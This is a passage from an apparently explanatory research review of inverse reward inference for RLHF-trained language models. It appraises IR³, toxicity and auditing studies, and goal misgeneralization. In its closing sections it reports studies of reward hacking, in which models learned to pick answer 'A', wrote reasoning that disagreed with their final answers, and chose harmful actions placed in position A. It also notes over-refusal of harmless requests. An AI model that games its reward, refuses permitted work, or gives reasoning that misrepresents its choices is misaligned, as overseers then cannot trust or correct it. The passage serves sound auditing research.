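| Known reward model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Win rate after retraining |
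|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.89 | 0.87 | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.91 | 0.89 | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.88 | 0.86 | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 45.8% |

The correlation of 0.89 in the abstract matches the average of the Pearson figures. The introduction overstates this result by saying the correlation is at least 0.89 for every reward model. It also says the win rates are within 2 percentage points of 50%, but only three of the five are.

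The retrained models are still very close to the originals. GPT-4 could detect larger differences, since in a comparison of methods the starting model won only 18.2% of the time and a model trained to imitate the original's answers won 38.5%. The known reward averaged 2.15 for the starting model, 4.41 for the retrained model and 4.55 for the original, so retraining on the inferred reward recovered about 94% of the improvement.

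Beigi and colleagues also cite the small divergence between the retrained and original models, which was 0.024 in the same comparison. But the starting model's divergence from the original was only 0.046, so by this measure retraining closed about half the gap.

The best imitation came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers without inferring a separate reward. It reached a win rate of 49.6%. Beigi and colleagues expected this and prefer their method because it produces a reward that they can inspect. But since a model can reproduce the behaviour without such a reward, the correlations are better evidence of reward recovery than the win rates.

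The method also needs many examples of the demonstrator's behaviour. With Ultra-RM, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of answers to 0.89 with 50,000, but did not rise further with 100,000.

### How closely does real training follow the formula?

IR³ inverts the formula that solves the objective used to train the demonstrator. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the same relationship for the difference in reward between two answers, and this relationship holds for the optimal policy. The test is close to a matched test because the demonstrator and the method share an objective, a penalty and a starting model.

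Beigi and colleagues trained the demonstrator with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that only approximates the optimum, so its behavior doesn't completely match the formula. The high correlations show that the approximation was good enough in these experiments, which the mathematics alone couldn't guarantee.

Models trained in other ways could depart further from the formula. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that developers "often" add the penalty, which implies some don't. Without it, the optimal model is an ordinary optimal demonstrator, and its behaviour reveals less about the reward.

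Training can also miss rare answers. Suppose a starting model gives answers A and B about half the time each and answer C once in 10,000 attempts. The rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C, and ε is 0.5. The optimal model would give C about 1% of the time. But if C never comes up during training, its probability may fall by the same factor as B's. The formula would then give C the same reward as B, although the reward model scores C highest.

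An auditor also needs the version of the model from just before RLHF, which outsiders may not have. If the auditor uses an earlier version, the inferred reward will also include the effects of any training stages between that version and RLHF.

This doesn't show up in the formula's output, because the formula can turn the difference between almost any two models into a reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses this property deliberately. It computes the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, into Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model. That reward is useful for comparing the two models, but nobody produced Llama from Gemma this way, so it isn't a reward that anyone used in training.

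Researchers could measure these risks with mismatched tests, for example by training the demonstrator without a penalty or giving the method the wrong starting model.

### Tests on models trained to avoid toxic language

An earlier study, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), used much smaller models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The known reward was a classifier that scored text for toxicity. After training the models on it, Joselowitz and colleagues fitted a reward that scored non-toxic outputs from the trained models above toxic outputs from the originals. Choosing the examples this way built strong evidence of the goal into the data, and an auditor who didn't know the goal wouldn't know to sort outputs by toxicity.

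The paper reports that the inferred rewards classified 84.15% of sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. The error rates in its appendix imply lower accuracy on the test sentences, 74.6% and 84.6%.

These figures all measure agreement with human labels, not with the classifier that supplied the training reward. For the larger model, the inferred reward agreed with that classifier on only 72.0% of the test sentences. The inferred reward was right and the classifier wrong on 14.6%, and the reverse was true on the other 13.4%. Joselowitz and colleagues treat the cases where the inferred reward did better as a strength, which makes sense for building a toxicity filter. But an accurate reconstruction of the training reward would have repeated the classifier's mistakes.

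Some of the models hardly changed during training. The reward inferred from the smaller of these labelled every test sentence non-toxic. It completely failed to recover the training reward, but it may have been a reasonable description of the model, which had learned little from that reward.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to improve the inference by giving extra weight to pairs of outputs that the inferred reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. Their models had 135 million to 410 million parameters. The results for the largest include how well the inferred reward separated preferred outputs from the others (AUC, where 1 is perfect) and its simplified STARC distance from the known reward (where 0 is perfect).

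| Maximum-entropy method | AUC | Distance from known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures found from its own scores | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight on failures found from toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The method that best predicted which outputs were preferred recovered a reward further from the known one than standard IRL did, although the paper's text wrongly describes its distance as the smallest. The method that came closest to the known reward used toxicity labels, which an auditor would have only if they already suspected what the reward was. In a retraining test, about 6% of outputs were toxic with a failure-weighted reward, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the known reward.

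*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its method estimates a probability distribution over rewards and updates it in five rounds. For toxicity, the inferred reward scored the trained model's output higher than the original's in 75.2% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model and 77.3% with the 8-billion-parameter one. For helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. Even the known reward might not reach 100% on this measure, because the original model sometimes produces the better text.

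When Bou and colleagues retrained a model on the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic language by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", a problem that these percentages might not reflect. Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and lowered toxicity about as much as training on the known reward did. Yet in a separate comparison, a reward inferred in a single round had a pairwise accuracy of 76.0%, slightly higher than the 75.2% after five rounds.

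Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a narrower distribution over rewards, but the earlier discounting example showed that a narrower distribution doesn't guarantee a correct reward. They acknowledge that their reward can only be a weighted sum of fixed text features, which may be too simple for complex behaviour.

### Training reward, acquired objective and human preference

A high score in these studies can refer to three different things:

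| Target | What it is | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The function that scored the model during training | Compare the inferred reward with that function |
| Acquired objective | The goal that best explains the trained model's behaviour, including in new situations | Observe the model where possible goals conflict |
| Human preference | What people actually want from the model | Ask people to judge new outputs |

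The training reward can differ from human preference because a reward model only approximates that preference. Some of its errors may come from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that reward models based on Llama and Gemma differ in how they score words related to agency and communion, roughly achievement and connection with others. The underlying language models differ in the same way.

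Beigi and colleagues use IR³ to look for such errors. They break the inferred reward into features and find those that are unusually active in a set of known bad answers. For a model biased towards long answers, they found 22 such features, including signs of repetition and padding. In another experiment, they penalised the features linked to excessive caution. The model's refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. Recovering the training reward, including its faults, therefore has a practical benefit. But the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of a fault, so it is less useful for finding faults that nobody has noticed.

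### When an agent learns a different goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest example of the difference between the training reward and the objective an agent acquires. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

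Suppose a researcher ran a recovery test using only the training levels. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end would explain the agent's behaviour equally well. A method that looks for valuable objects would infer the coin reward and pass. One that looks for valuable places would infer the other reward and fail, even though its answer would better predict what the agent does next, because the test compares answers with the known reward and not with the agent's actual goal.

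The two goals don't have to match perfectly. In another game, agents collected keys and earned a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce during training, with half as many keys as chests. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though spare keys were worthless and the delay reduced their discounted reward.

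More varied training can help. Agents pursued the coin in CoinRun much more reliably when it was in a random place in just 2% of training levels. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found the same kind of failure even in randomly generated gridworlds. Training was more robust when it concentrated on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result.

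Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, created a similar problem for language models. They trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions where the correct answer was always option A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. On new questions with shuffled answers, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right. Without the biased training, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so the same reward led to different goals in different models.

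Some models could still do the mathematics. In about 66% of cases, another language model judged that the biased Qwen2.5-3B model's written reasoning supported the correct answer but its final choice was wrong. An auditor who read only the reasoning would conclude that the model was trying to answer correctly, while its final choices would suggest a preference for A.

Mishra and colleagues also asked a biased 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. A method given only the first arrangement could infer a preference for harm, but swapping the options shows that the model was responding to position. The test used a single question, asked 50 times in each arrangement, so it is weak evidence about the model's values in general.

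Models like these could provide a better test of whether IRL can recover the objective a model acquired in training. Researchers would apply IRL to behaviour from situations where the training reward and the suspected goal conflict, then check whether the inferred reward predicts the model's choices in further situations. For the biased Llama model, an inferred reward for correct answers would match the training reward but wrongly predict most of the model's choices.

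Researchers infer the suspected goal from the agent's behaviour, and other goals may fit the same behaviour. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of a level might be trying to move right or to reach the wall there. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues supported moving right. They also found that the part of the agent that predicts future reward had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions. Even with full access to the network, a researcher might not find a single reward that describes the whole agent.
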